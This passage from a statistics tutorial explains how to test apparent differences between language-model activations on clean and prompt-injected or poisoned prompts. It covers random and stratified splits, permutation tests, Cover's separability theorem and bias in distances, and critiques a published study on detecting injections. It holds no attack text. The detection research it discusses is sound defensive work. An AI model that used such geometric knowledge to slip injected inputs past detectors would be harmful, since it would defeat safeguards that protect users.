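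The analyst needs enough splits to see this. In the example, the result of a single random mixed split has a standard deviation of 0.158, so a value of 0.2 would be unremarkable. Averaging 100 splits reduces the standard deviation to 0.016, so an average of 0.2 would clearly indicate a fault.

When an analyst repeatedly splits a fixed set of scores into random halves of size n, the variance of D is exactly $2S^2/n$, where $S^2$ is the sample variance of the whole set. This holds even if the scores are not independent, so agreement with the formula is no evidence of independence. For example, if ten prompts come from the same document, a random split scatters them across both groups and hides their dependence. The analyst would have to split by whole documents instead (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?").

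A real class gap makes the differences from random mixed splits spread more widely than those from stratified splits, but both stay centred on zero. The effect is weak unless the gap is large. The spread from random splits is 12% wider at g = 1 and 2.7 times as wide at g = 5. Comparing the two classes directly is much more sensitive to a gap.

Small differences between same-class halves do not show that a class is uniform either. Suppose half of the poisoned prompts lead to refusals, with an average score of 0, and the other half lead to compliance, with an average score of 2. If each subtype has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the whole class is 2. The difference between the average scores of two random halves of 1,000 prompts each would have a standard deviation of only 0.06, because both halves contain nearly the same share of refusals. Random halves also have similar prompt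 lengths and topics, so comparing them can't reveal a confound between clean and poisoned prompts (see "What can a label shuffle not rule out?").

### A published example with the local dispersion ratio

Fay and colleagues ran both same-class and mixed controls in their study of prompt injection. One statistic was the local dispersion ratio from the first section, which takes a point's nearest neighbours and divides their total variance outside the widest direction by their variance along it. With k = 30, the neighbours can vary in at most 29 directions around their mean, so the ratio is at most 28, which it reaches when the variance is equal in all 29 directions.

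In the real comparison, the clean prompts had a higher average ratio than the injected prompts in layers 1 to 8 of the six models. At layer 16 the injected prompts often had the higher average, especially when the model carried out or ignored the injection, but refused injections usually had lower ratios. Fay and colleagues tested each layer with Welch's t-test, which compares the studentized difference S from the previous section with a t distribution.

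Fay and colleagues then ran three controls "to confirm" that these differences came from poisoning rather than random partitioning. They split the clean set and the poisoned set each in two, and randomly divided a combined pool into two balanced groups. The same-class differences stayed close to zero, but the mixed groups showed "systematic deviations that mirror the clean–poisoned separation". They interpret the first result as confirming that variability within each class is negligible, and the second as evidence that the ratio captures genuine geometric differences.

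The same-class result is evidence that the procedure does not automatically create a large gap between two groups. It does not show that variation within each class is negligible, because large random halves of even a varied class give similar results. The poisoned class was evidently varied, since refused and executed injections had different ratios at layer 16.

The choice of k also makes the same-class baseline too lenient. Of the neighbourhood sizes tried, k = 30 gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned points (see the first section). The clean-against-poisoned comparison benefited from this search, but the paper describes no similar search for each split. If an analyst tried five values of k with independent results and kept the largest difference, that difference would have a median size of about 1.5 standard deviations when nothing differed, compared with 0.7 for a single value.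 Results for neighbouring values of k are correlated, so the true inflation would be smaller (see "How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?").

Neighbourhoods also overlap, so two nearby points share most of their 30 neighbours and have almost the same ratio. As a result, 1,000 ratios contain less information than 1,000 independent measurements. Welch's test assumes they are independent, which probably makes its p-values too small. Repeated same-class splits can estimate the noise better if the analyst recomputes the neighbours within each group.

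### Why would random mixed groups differ systematically?

The mixed result is harder to accept as support. By the mirror-image argument, a random partition is as likely to give a positive difference as a negative one, however large the gap between clean and poisoned prompts. Something other than the gap must therefore explain any systematic deviation. This objection is our own, and there are at least four possible explanations for such a deviation.

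The simplest explanation is unequal composition. "Balanced" may mean only that the groups were the same size, not that they had equal shares of each class. If group A were 60% clean and group B 40% clean, we would expect a difference of about 20% of the class gap. Even a fair random partition produces some imbalance, which typically shifts the difference by 7% of the gap with 100 prompts per group, or by 2% with 1,000.

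A chance imbalance could explain why the mixed results mirrored the real ones. An analyst who uses one partition for the whole model has the same imbalance at every layer, so the expected difference at each layer is roughly a fixed fraction of that layer's class gap. Plotted across layers, it would look like a small copy of the clean-poisoned curve, including the reversal in the middle layers. Another random partition would be equally likely to produce the same curve upside down. The pattern would reflect a real gap, but only because the split happened to be unbalanced, and comparing clean with poisoned prompts directly measures that gap much better. Noise within the classes would also obscure the copy unless the gap were more than about twice the within-class standard deviation.

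Using too few partitions could have a similar effect even without a class gap. Activations at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so a group that happens to contain unusual prompts may differ in the same direction at many layers. A plot with 32 layers might then seem to show 32 consistent deviations, although they all come from one chance split. Fay and colleagues do not report how many partitions they drew for the dispersion ratio.

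Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a control for this problem in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*. They tested whether one language model beats another on mathematics problems, including 30 from the 2025 AIME competition. To measure the false positive rate, they randomly shuffled the two models' responses so that neither shuffled set had a built-in advantage. They used one shuffle for 50 tests, each on a random sample of problems, then repeated the whole procedure 50 times with new shuffles.

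The new shuffles are necessary because a single shuffle can favor one set by chance. Suppose that on 10 of the 30 problems, exactly one model is right, and that the shuffle randomly decides which set gets each correct response. One of the two sets will get at least seven of the ten about 34% of the time. That advantage would persist through all 50 tests on the same shuffle and would average out only over many shuffles.

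A coding or labelling error is also possible. The caption for the dispersion-ratio controls describes the difference in every panel as clean minus poisoned, but neither group in a mixed split is the clean one. The caption may have been copied from the real comparison. But if the code also kept the original labels and compared the clean members of the mixed pool with the poisoned ones, it repeated the real comparison, and the results would reproduce the clean-poisoned separation by construction.

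Finally, the code may have searched for neighbours among the wrong points. For a fair mixed split, it has to find each point's neighbours within that point's own mixed group. If it searched for group A's neighbours among clean points and group B's among poisoned points, the ratios would mostly reflect the clean and poisoned clouds, regardless of which prompts were in the groups.

Mixing also changes the ratio, even if neither cloud of points changes shape. Suppose that a point's neighbours have variance v in each of 29 directions, so the ratio is 28v/v = 28. If half of the neighbours come instead from a second cloud whose centre is δ away along one of these directions, the variance in that direction rises to v + δ²/4. When δ²/4 = 3v, the ratio falls to 28v/4v = 7. This affects both mixed groups equally, so it can't make them differ, but a mixed group's ratio isn't comparable with a single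 class's.

Fay and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and revised it in October, and ICLR 2026 later accepted it. The conference version still does not resolve the question, because it does not specify the composition of the mixed groups, the number of partitions or the source of the neighbours. A rerun with 1,000 partitions per layer could settle the question, as long as it recorded the number of clean points in each group and found neighbours within each group. The average difference should be close to zero at every layer, and any other result would mean the calculation contained an error.

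The clean-poisoned gap could still be real despite these results. The evidence for it comes from the direct comparison, and an ambiguous mixed control neither strengthens nor refutes that evidence.

### Cosine distance and three bootstrap iterations

Fay and colleagues ran parallel controls on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. At each layer, they drew subsamples of 5,000 change vectors each and computed the average distance between pairs of vectors within each subsample. Poisoned vectors were typically more spread out than clean ones in the deeper layers. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, they were noticeably less spread out in the middle layers.

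The mixed groups in this analysis were stratified, each half clean and half poisoned, so unequal composition could not cause a difference between them. The discussion gives results for clean against poisoned vectors but not for the same-class or mixed controls.

As with the dispersion ratio, the analyst should compare mixed groups with each other rather than with the pure classes. About half of the pairs in a stratified group join a clean vector to a poisoned one. If the average distance were 0.2 between clean vectors, 0.3 between poisoned vectors and 0.5 across classes, each mixed group would have an average distance of (0.2 + 0.3)/4 + 0.5/2 = 0.375. Both groups would look more spread out than either class without differing from each other.

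The significance test is a bigger problem. For each comparison, Fay and colleagues used three bootstrap iterations to produce two sets of average distances, then applied Welch's t-test to them. With only three values in each set, the means of the two sets must differ by at least 2.3 within-set standard deviations to pass the 0.05 cut-off, so a same-class control could miss a considerable difference (see "What does it mean when a control finds no difference?").

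More iterations would not solve the problem, because a bootstrap iteration reuses the same prompts and adds no new data. If the averages differ by one standard deviation, three iterations per side give p ≈ 0.29, while 100 give p below one in a billion. The analyst could make almost any difference significant by running more iterations. The classifier that Fay and colleagues trained on subsamples raises a related issue (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?").

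The test can also produce false positives in a same-class split. Suppose an analyst divides the clean prompts in half once, then repeatedly bootstraps each half at its full size. The halves come from the same distribution but differ slightly by chance, and every iteration preserves that difference. If the results are roughly normal, Welch's test gives a false positive about 19% of the time with three iterations per half, and about 84% of the time with 100. The problem would be milder if the subsamples were much smaller than the halves, as they may have been in this study.

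In a sounder test, the analyst makes a new random split each time, computes one difference per split, and compares the real difference with the range of these split differences. More splits make the estimate of that range more precise but don't narrow the range itself, so extra computation can't make a difference significant.

### Two groups of images without animals

Groups other than random halves can also lack the property of interest. Bashari and colleagues also applied a two-sample test to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used it to look for evidence that one attention head, a component that passes information between patches, had a role specific to one property of the images.

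Suppose a head's output differs between images with and without animals. As a control, the analyst could compare its output on two disjoint groups of images without animals, such as vehicles and furniture. If the head responds only to animals, its output should be similar for both groups.

The groups in this null are only approximately exchangeable, because vehicles and furniture differ in colour, texture and background. If the analyst had pooled all the images without animals and divided them at random, swapping the group labels would not change the joint distribution. Vehicles are more often outdoors, so a head that responds slightly to outdoor scenes would produce different mean outputs for the two groups even though neither contains animals. If the means differed by 0.2 standard deviations, a test with 100 images per group would detect the difference about 29% of the time. The difference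 between vehicles and furniture would be real, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude from detecting it that the procedure was faulty.

The control is still useful because it shows how large a difference unrelated content can produce. Suppose that the true mean output varies between categories with a standard deviation τ. The difference between two categories then has variance

$$2\tau^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

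With τ = 0.3, s = 1 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.45 for category splits and 0.14 for random halves of the same size. A gap of 0.4 between dogs and vehicles would be 2.8 standard deviations for random halves, but less than one for category splits. Such a gap would be good evidence that the head's output differs between dogs and vehicles, but poor evidence that it differs because dogs are animals.

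Collecting more images of dogs and vehicles barely reduces the standard deviation, because the term $2\tau^2$ does not depend on n. With 10,000 images per group, the standard deviation is still 0.42. Adding categories helps far more. If the 100 images on each side came equally from 20 categories, the category term would shrink to $2\tau^2/20$ and the standard deviation would fall to 0.17. The same reasoning applies to clean prompts on two different topics. They make a stricter comparison than two random halves of the clean set, but they are not exchangeable either.

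## Why can randomly labelled points be separated perfectly in high dimensions?

The calculations with random splits used a direction the analyst had fixed in advance. A probe's direction is fitted to the labels, so it can separate randomly labelled groups better than a fixed direction can. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, some direction separates the two groups perfectly even if a coin toss decided every label.

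Suppose we want a probe whose weighted sum is exactly +1 for every activation labelled clean and −1 for every activation labelled poisoned. This gives 200 equations, one per prompt, with 4,096 unknown weights. A solution exists for any labelling if the 200 activation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Noise in the coordinates makes this almost certain, although two identical activations would violate the condition.

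The argument works for any labelling and for any other target values. The analyst could find one set of weights that places the 200 prompts in three clumps or at equal intervals, and could use two sets to arrange them into any scatter plot.

### How many labellings can a plane separate?

With more points than coordinates, the equations generally have no exact solution, but a plane may still separate the classes. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used a counting theorem to show how often this happens. N points have $2^N$ possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is then

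$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

A plane that doesn't have to pass through the origin has one more adjustable number, so d + 1 replaces d. For four points on a sheet of paper, a line can therefore separate C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

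Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that was separable before remains separable with at least one of the two labels for the new point. It remains separable with both if some separating plane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of the plane puts the point on either side. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) labellings have this property. Therefore

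$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and working back to a single point, which has two labellings, gives the sum above.

Dividing the formula by $2^N$ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N ≤ d, this probability is 1, so every labelling is separable. When N = 2d, it is exactly one half, and Cover calls 2d the natural separating capacity. The fraction drops sharply around this point. With 4,096 coordinates, a plane can separate about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points, half of the labellings of 8,192 and about 1% of the labellings of 8,400. The running example has only 200 prompts, far fewer than the number of coordinates, so all $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ labellings are separable.

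In the probe experiment by Fay and colleagues, the training set had 1,400 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. With fewer activations than coordinates, a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights could have fitted any labels. The reported accuracies are informative only because they were measured on the other 600 activations.

In an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) also examines what a perfect fit implies about a new point. A new point is ambiguous if one separating plane puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, every new prompt is ambiguous, because it only adds a 201st equation, which is solvable with either label. Even with three times as many points as coordinates, about half of new points are ambiguous when the labels are random but happen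 to be separable. Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice: points in a real class tend to bunch together, and training algorithms are more likely to find some separating planes than others.

### Equal distances and right angles

*Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) describes the shape that a few points form in many dimensions. Suppose each of a point's $d$ coordinates is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every point is then about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, every two points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, and the lines from the origin to any two points meet at nearly a right angle. With $d$ = 4,096, nearly all distances between the 200 prompts would be within 3 of 90.5, and nearly all angles would be between 87 and 93 degrees.

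Points at equal distances from one another form a regular simplex, the general version of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Hall and colleagues use sets of three random points to illustrate how this shape emerges as the number of dimensions grows. In 2 dimensions the triangles vary widely in shape, in 20 they are roughly equilateral, and in 20,000 they are almost exactly equilateral. The remaining randomness is mainly in the orientation of the simplex.

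Every split of a regular simplex's 200 corners into two groups of 100 has the same geometry, so if poisoning has no effect, the points should separate equally well under the real labels and under shuffled ones.

### Two clean clumps from random labels

Many papers show a plot in which the analyst has found a direction from the labels and projected the same points onto it. The simplest choice is the direction from one group mean to the other. With n points per group and independent noise in each coordinate, the two means are typically

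$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{8192}{100}} \approx 9.05$$

apart (see "Why do distances and similarity scores come out above zero when nothing is there?"). Along this direction, each group's points have a standard deviation of only about 1. The plot therefore shows two clumps nine standard deviations apart, with no overlap, although the labels are random. New points from the same source would form a single clump on this plot, because the direction reflects noise in the original 200.

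If poisoning does move activations by 2 standard deviations along one fixed direction, the gap in the plot increases only from 9.05 to about 9.27, so the plot looks almost the same with this large effect as with no effect. For new prompts, the gap along the fitted direction is about 0.43, and a classifier that uses this direction, with its threshold halfway between the means, is right about 59% of the time. A classifier that used the true direction would be right 84% of the time.

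The solution to the ±1 equations at the start gives a direction along which every clean point has one value and every poisoned point has another. Statisticians call this data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that, once the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one, there are directions with no variance within either class. The maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two piles farthest apart. For the 200 random points, the piles would be about 8.8 apart. The support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes, also tends to pile points at the edges of that margin.

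Piling can occur even when the difference between groups is real. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies directions along which independent test points also pile up, so that classification of new data approaches perfect accuracy as the dimension grows. Whether piling reflects a real difference depends on where new points fall along the direction.

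### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain imaging has the same problem, since one scan measures thousands of locations. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result is not independent of the selection. They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in 57 (42%). Another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They do not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because some distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

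Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had scored a classifier on its own training points. The errors they found came from selection, which can distort results in a similar way. In their demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures, in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the category of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

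The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the chance level of 50%. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. Separating the training and test runs had not prevented the inflated accuracy, because the selection favoured voxels in which the noise happened to agree across both sets of runs. An analyst makes the same mistake by picking the 50 most discriminating neurons using all 200 prompts and only then splitting the prompts into training and test sets.

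Strict statistical thresholds do not prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the selected voxels. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 0.01 level in 9. The region was real, but selection at its edges favoured voxels where noise had raised the response to A.

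Sorting can have a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons, then divide the neurons by their baseline activity. The neurons with low baselines seem to become more active. Some had low baselines only because of noise, so their next measurements would be higher anyway. The same would happen if an analyst sorted a model's neurons by their average on clean prompts, then used the same prompts to measure the change under poisoning.

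### What held-out data cures

Held-out data removes the bias from fitting and selection if it isn't used to choose anything, including the layer, neurons, direction or threshold. The analyst can also use cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data in each round until every prompt has been used as test data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone from scratch in each round.

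Splitting the data is unnecessary if the selection is independent of the result when there is no effect, but this condition is easy to get wrong. Suppose an analyst selects neurons with a high average of the clean mean and the poisoned mean, then tests the difference between the two means. With equal variances and 100 prompts per class, noise in the average is uncorrelated with noise in the difference. With 180 clean and 20 poisoned prompts, the poisoned mean is much noisier, so high averages tend to come from upward noise in the poisoned mean. The correlation between the average and the clean-minus-poisoned difference is then −0.8, so the selected neurons will seem to respond more to poisoned prompts.

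Some problems remain even with held-out data. If prompts from one document appear in both the training and test sets, the test data is not really new (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?"). A difference in length will also appear in both sets (see "What can a label shuffle not rule out?"). An analyst who tries many probes and reports the best test score has used the test data to select the probe. Test accuracy is also noisy. With 60 held-out prompts, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a single result of 60% is weak evidence of a difference.

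Classes can differ even when accuracy on held-out data is poor, as in the earlier example where a large effect gave 59% accuracy. Hall and colleagues find an extreme version of this when only a fixed number of coordinates differ between the classes. As more noisy coordinates are added, standard classifiers eventually assign every new point to the same class.

### Fit, project, shuffle and refit

A permutation test can also account for a fitted direction, without setting any data aside. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, call their version DiProPerm. For the running example, it works as follows:

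1. Train a linear classifier on the 200 labelled activations and take its direction.
2. Project all 200 activations onto this direction and compute a statistic, such as the gap between the two projected means.
3. Shuffle the labels, train the classifier again on the shuffled labels, project the activations onto the new direction and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times and compare the real statistic with the shuffled ones.

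Retraining in step 3 is essential. If an analyst kept the original direction and shuffled only the labels of the projected points, pure noise would give a gap of 9.05 under the original labels, while the shuffled gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.65. The test would report a difference almost every time. With retraining, each direction trained on shuffled labels can fit noise just as the original could, so the false positive rate is correct for the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal.

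Wei and colleagues demonstrated the test on two groups of 50 points drawn from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution. They used distance weighted discrimination, a classifier related to the support vector machine that reduces data piling by giving every point some influence on the direction. The groups were very well separated when projected onto the fitted direction. When the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the direction, the shuffled groups were separated about equally well, and the gap between the original groups was not unusual among 100 gaps from shuffled labels.

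They then applied the test to the activity of 9,674 genes in breast cancer patients. In a set of 50 patients, the projections of two subtypes, luminal A and luminal B, did not overlap. In another set of 80 patients, the projections of the luminal subtypes overlapped slightly with those of two other subtypes, HER and basal. The difference looked larger in the plots of the first set, but it was not significant under DiProPerm, while the difference in the second set was highly significant. Such a reversal is more likely with smaller samples, because noise produces a larger gap when each group has fewer points.

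The later software package *diproperm* (Allmon, Marron and Hudgens, 2020) follows the same steps. Its example uses 50 mushrooms, 12 in one class and 38 in the other, described by 112 yes-or-no features. The real gap between edible and poisonous mushrooms was more than 2, while the gaps after shuffling the labels centred on about 0.4. The package also reports a z-score, here 13.2, which is the number of standard deviations between the real gap and the average shuffled gap. The z-score helps to compare two results that both reach the smallest possible p-value, but converting one this large into a probability would require assuming that the normal distribution holds far into its tail.

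Allmon and colleagues describe the test as exact at any sample size. This guarantee applies to ordinary random shuffles, which their package offers as an option. By default, the package uses balanced permutations, which can make p-values too small (see "How does shuffling labels show what chance would produce?").

### The choice of direction and statistic

Wei and colleagues analysed the mean-difference direction mathematically. If the statistic is the gap between the group means after projection onto this direction, it equals the distance between the original group means. The permutation test described earlier for the running example was therefore a form of DiProPerm.

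Lu and Qiao (2018) point out in *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* that permuting a raw distance may not work when d is much larger than the number of points, because noise summed over all the dimensions hides the real difference. This lowers the test's power but doesn't cause false positives. A real shift of 0.4 standard deviations along one direction adds 0.16 to the squared distance between means, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A shift of 2 standard deviations adds 4, and the test would detect it about 70% of the time. Lu and Qiao present DiProPerm as the remedy, but with the mean-difference direction and the plain gap, it is the same test as permuting the raw distance. Only a different direction or statistic can improve its power.

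In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, distance weighted discrimination had much more power than the mean-difference direction. The two classes had means of 3 and −3 in the first coordinate, and each class was split into two clusters, at 30 and −30 in the second coordinate. With 50 points per class, chance differences in how many points fell in each cluster separated the class means by about 6 in the second coordinate, as much as the real difference in the first. The mean-difference direction was therefore often misleading. Prompts on two very different topics could create the same problem for activations.

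Changing the statistic is riskier. Studentizing the projected gap (dividing it by its standard error) makes a test of equal means more reliable when the direction is fixed in advance, but can make it less reliable when the direction is fitted. Wei and colleagues compared two groups of 50 points with the same true mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and the other with a standard deviation of 10. The studentized gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ with the real labels, reaching about 32 when d = 1,000, but stays near 10 with shuffled labels however large d becomes.

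Each point contributes to its own group's mean, which pulls the fitted direction slightly towards it. Longer vectors pull the direction more strongly, and their projections land farther out. With the real labels, all vectors in a group have similar lengths, so their projections shift by similar amounts and the group stays compact. A shuffled group mixes long and short vectors, whose projections spread out along the direction and increase the standard error.

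The difference in spread can be small. In the running example, with independent coordinates, equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the studentized version would reject about half the time at the 0.05 cut-off. These rejections are false positives if the claim is about means. Wei and colleagues prove that the plain gap has the correct false positive rate when testing for equal means, if the data are normally distributed and the groups are the same size.

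### How real activations differ from random points

The figures for random points assume that all 4,096 coordinates vary equally and independently. Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007) showed in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* that the simplex geometry does not require near-independence. But it breaks down if a few directions carry most of the variance, which is common in trained networks.

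We can measure this with an effective number of dimensions. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the variances of the activations along perpendicular directions, chosen so that the data are uncorrelated between them. Then define

$$k = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If all the variances are equal, k = d. If ten equal variances make up almost the whole total, k is about 10. For normally distributed noise, the gap between two randomly labelled groups along their mean-difference direction is about $\sqrt{2k/n}$ standard deviations, and distances between points vary by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$. With 100 prompts per group, this gives:

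| Effective dimensions k | Gap between randomly labelled groups, in standard deviations | Typical variation in distances between points |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.05 | 1% |
| 500 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 10% |

At k = 50, randomly labelled groups would overlap heavily on the plot, so two well-separated clumps would be real evidence of a difference.

Cover's theorem still applies, because it doesn't depend on how much the points vary in each direction. A probe without a penalty on large weights can use directions with very little variance to fit any labels perfectly. Perfect separation would be surprising only if the activations lay exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. If that subspace had 50 dimensions, planes through the origin could separate fewer than one in a billion of the possible labellings of 200 points. Training the same probe on arbitrary labels, as in a control task, shows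 how much of its capacity to fit any labels the probe uses in practice (see "How should chance be measured for a trained probe or a searched-for result?").

*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why real classes are separable. Pictures of the same kind of object vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose and position, so their activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Zhang represents this by assuming that the total variance of a class stays below some constant C regardless of the number of coordinates, d. The variance of a class along a typical random direction is then at most about C/d, which approaches zero as d grows. If the coordinates were instead independent with equal variance, the variance along any direction would stay the same as d grew.

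Zhang then concludes that two such classes with different means become separable in high dimensions along almost any direction that is not perpendicular to the difference between the means, but this does not hold in general. Along a random direction, the gap between the means shrinks as fast as the spread within the classes. Suppose the classes differ only in one coordinate, where the means are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, and every other coordinate is constant. The total variance is bounded, but a random point from the higher class scores above one from the lower class only 76% of the time, however many constant coordinates we add. New points can be separated only if the variance within classes is small along the difference between the means, which bounded total variance alone does not guarantee.

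Whether a particular layer meets this condition, and how many effective dimensions it has, must be measured. Comparing a probe's result with simulated noise in 4,096 independent coordinates could therefore set the chance level far too high or, for other statistics, too low. Shuffling the labels of the real activations leaves the activations' correlations intact, so there is no need to estimate k.

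## Why do distances and similarity scores come out above zero when nothing is there?

The distance between two group means is above zero even when both groups come from the same source. Shuffling labels accounts for this bias. If both classes have the same distribution, the shuffled distances contain the same bias as the real one, so the p-value is valid. The bias still matters when an analyst interprets the distance itself or compares distances from groups of different sizes.

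### The size of the bias

Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the clean and poisoned means, and let $e$ be the sampling noise in the observed difference, so that $\bar{x} - \bar{y} = \delta + e$. Over many repetitions of the study, the average squared distance is

$$E\|\bar{x}-\bar{y}\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot E[e] + E\|e\|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages out, but the last term, a sum of squares, stays positive. With n clean and m poisoned prompts, the noise in coordinate j has variance $\sigma_j^2(1/n + 1/m)$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of that coordinate within each class. Adding up the coordinates gives

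$$E\|\bar{x}-\bar{y}\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \text{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class, and its trace, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the coordinates' variances. Correlations between coordinates do not change this average, but they make individual results vary more.

The running example has a variance of 1 in each of the 4,096 coordinates and 100 prompts per class, so the bias is 4,096 × 0.02 = 81.9. Its square root, about 9, is the gap between randomly labelled groups in the previous section.

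The bias also depends on the scale of the activations. If the total variance is four times as large at layer 30 as at layer 10, noise alone produces twice the distance at layer 30. A plot of distance by layer can therefore rise steadily even if poisoning has no effect.

Cosine distance between group means is also biased upward. Suppose both classes have a true mean of 0.1 in every coordinate, so the squared length of the true mean vector is about 41. With 100 prompts per class, noise adds another 41 to the squared length of each observed mean, but on average it adds nothing to their inner product. The cosine is then about 41/82, and the cosine distance is about 0.5 instead of 0. The bias is small if the true means are long compared with the noise.

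### Why a half-size control can look farther apart

An analyst with 100 clean prompts can split them into two groups of 50 as a control. The bias in the squared distance is then 4,096 × (1/50 + 1/50) = 163.8, so the two clean halves are about 12.8 apart. The full classes would be about 9 apart if there were no true difference between them.

This can hide a large effect. If poisoning shifts activations by 5 standard deviations along one direction, a classifier that uses this direction is right more than 99% of the time. The squared distance between 100 clean and 100 poisoned prompts is then about 81.9 + 25 = 106.9, so the distance is about 10.3. The distance between the clean halves is still larger, at 12.8, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that poisoning matters less than ordinary variation among clean prompts.

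A control with larger groups than the real comparison causes the opposite error, making chance differences look like a real effect. Suppose there are 1,000 clean prompts and 100 poisoned ones. Two clean halves of 500 are about 4.0 apart, while the full clean and poisoned sets are about 6.7 apart even when poisoning has no effect.

The group sizes in the control should therefore match those in the real comparison, unless the analyst uses an unbiased estimator. With 1,000 clean and 100 poisoned prompts, the analyst could split the clean set into 900 and 100. The distance expected by chance is then about 6.7, as it is for the real comparison. This works only if the two classes have about the same total variance. If the poisoned activations vary more, their mean is noisier than the mean of 100 clean ones.

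### Multiplying differences from independent halves

A cross-validated distance removes the bias by never multiplying a noisy number by itself. The analyst splits each class at random into halves A and B, computes the difference between the clean and poisoned means separately in each half, and takes the inner product of the two differences:

$$\hat{D} = (\bar{x}_A - \bar{y}_A)\cdot(\bar{x}_B - \bar{y}_B).$$

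Suppose one coordinate has no true difference, but noise makes the observed difference 0.3 in half A and −0.1 in half B. The squares, 0.09 and 0.01, are both positive, but the product is −0.03. Over many repetitions, the positive and negative products cancel. A true difference has the same sign in both halves, so its products add up, and the expected value of $\hat{D}$ is $\|\delta\|^2$.

A single split wastes some information. With no true difference in the running example, $\hat{D}$ has a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary squared distance. Averaging over all possible splits brings it down to about 1.8. This average has a simple formula:

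$$\|\bar{x}-\bar{y}\|^2 - \frac{\text{tr}(S_x)}{n} - \frac{\text{tr}(S_y)}{m},$$

where $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the sample covariance matrices of the two classes. In other words, the analyst can estimate the bias from the data and subtract it, without splitting anything.

The estimate averages zero when there is no difference, so it is sometimes negative. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back part of the bias, about 0.7 in the running example. The analyst should also average the squared estimates before taking any square root.

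With an unbiased estimator, the control has the same mean as a comparison with no true difference, but their spreads can still differ. For clean halves of 50, the standard deviation is about 3.6, twice as large as for groups of 100. Testing whether an observed value is within the range expected by chance therefore still requires control groups of the same size as the groups being compared.

The correction does not make a permutation test more powerful either. When the two groups are the same size, the corrected and uncorrected squared distances give exactly the same permutation p-value. Shuffling does not change the total variance of the pool, so when a shuffle increases the squared distance between the means, the variance within the groups falls by a fixed proportion of that increase. Both distances therefore rank the shuffles in the same order.

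The two halves must also be independent. If prompts from one document appear in both halves, the halves share some noise, and the product of their noise terms is positive on average (see "What should be shuffled when data points are not independent?").

### Estimates of dimensionality come out too low

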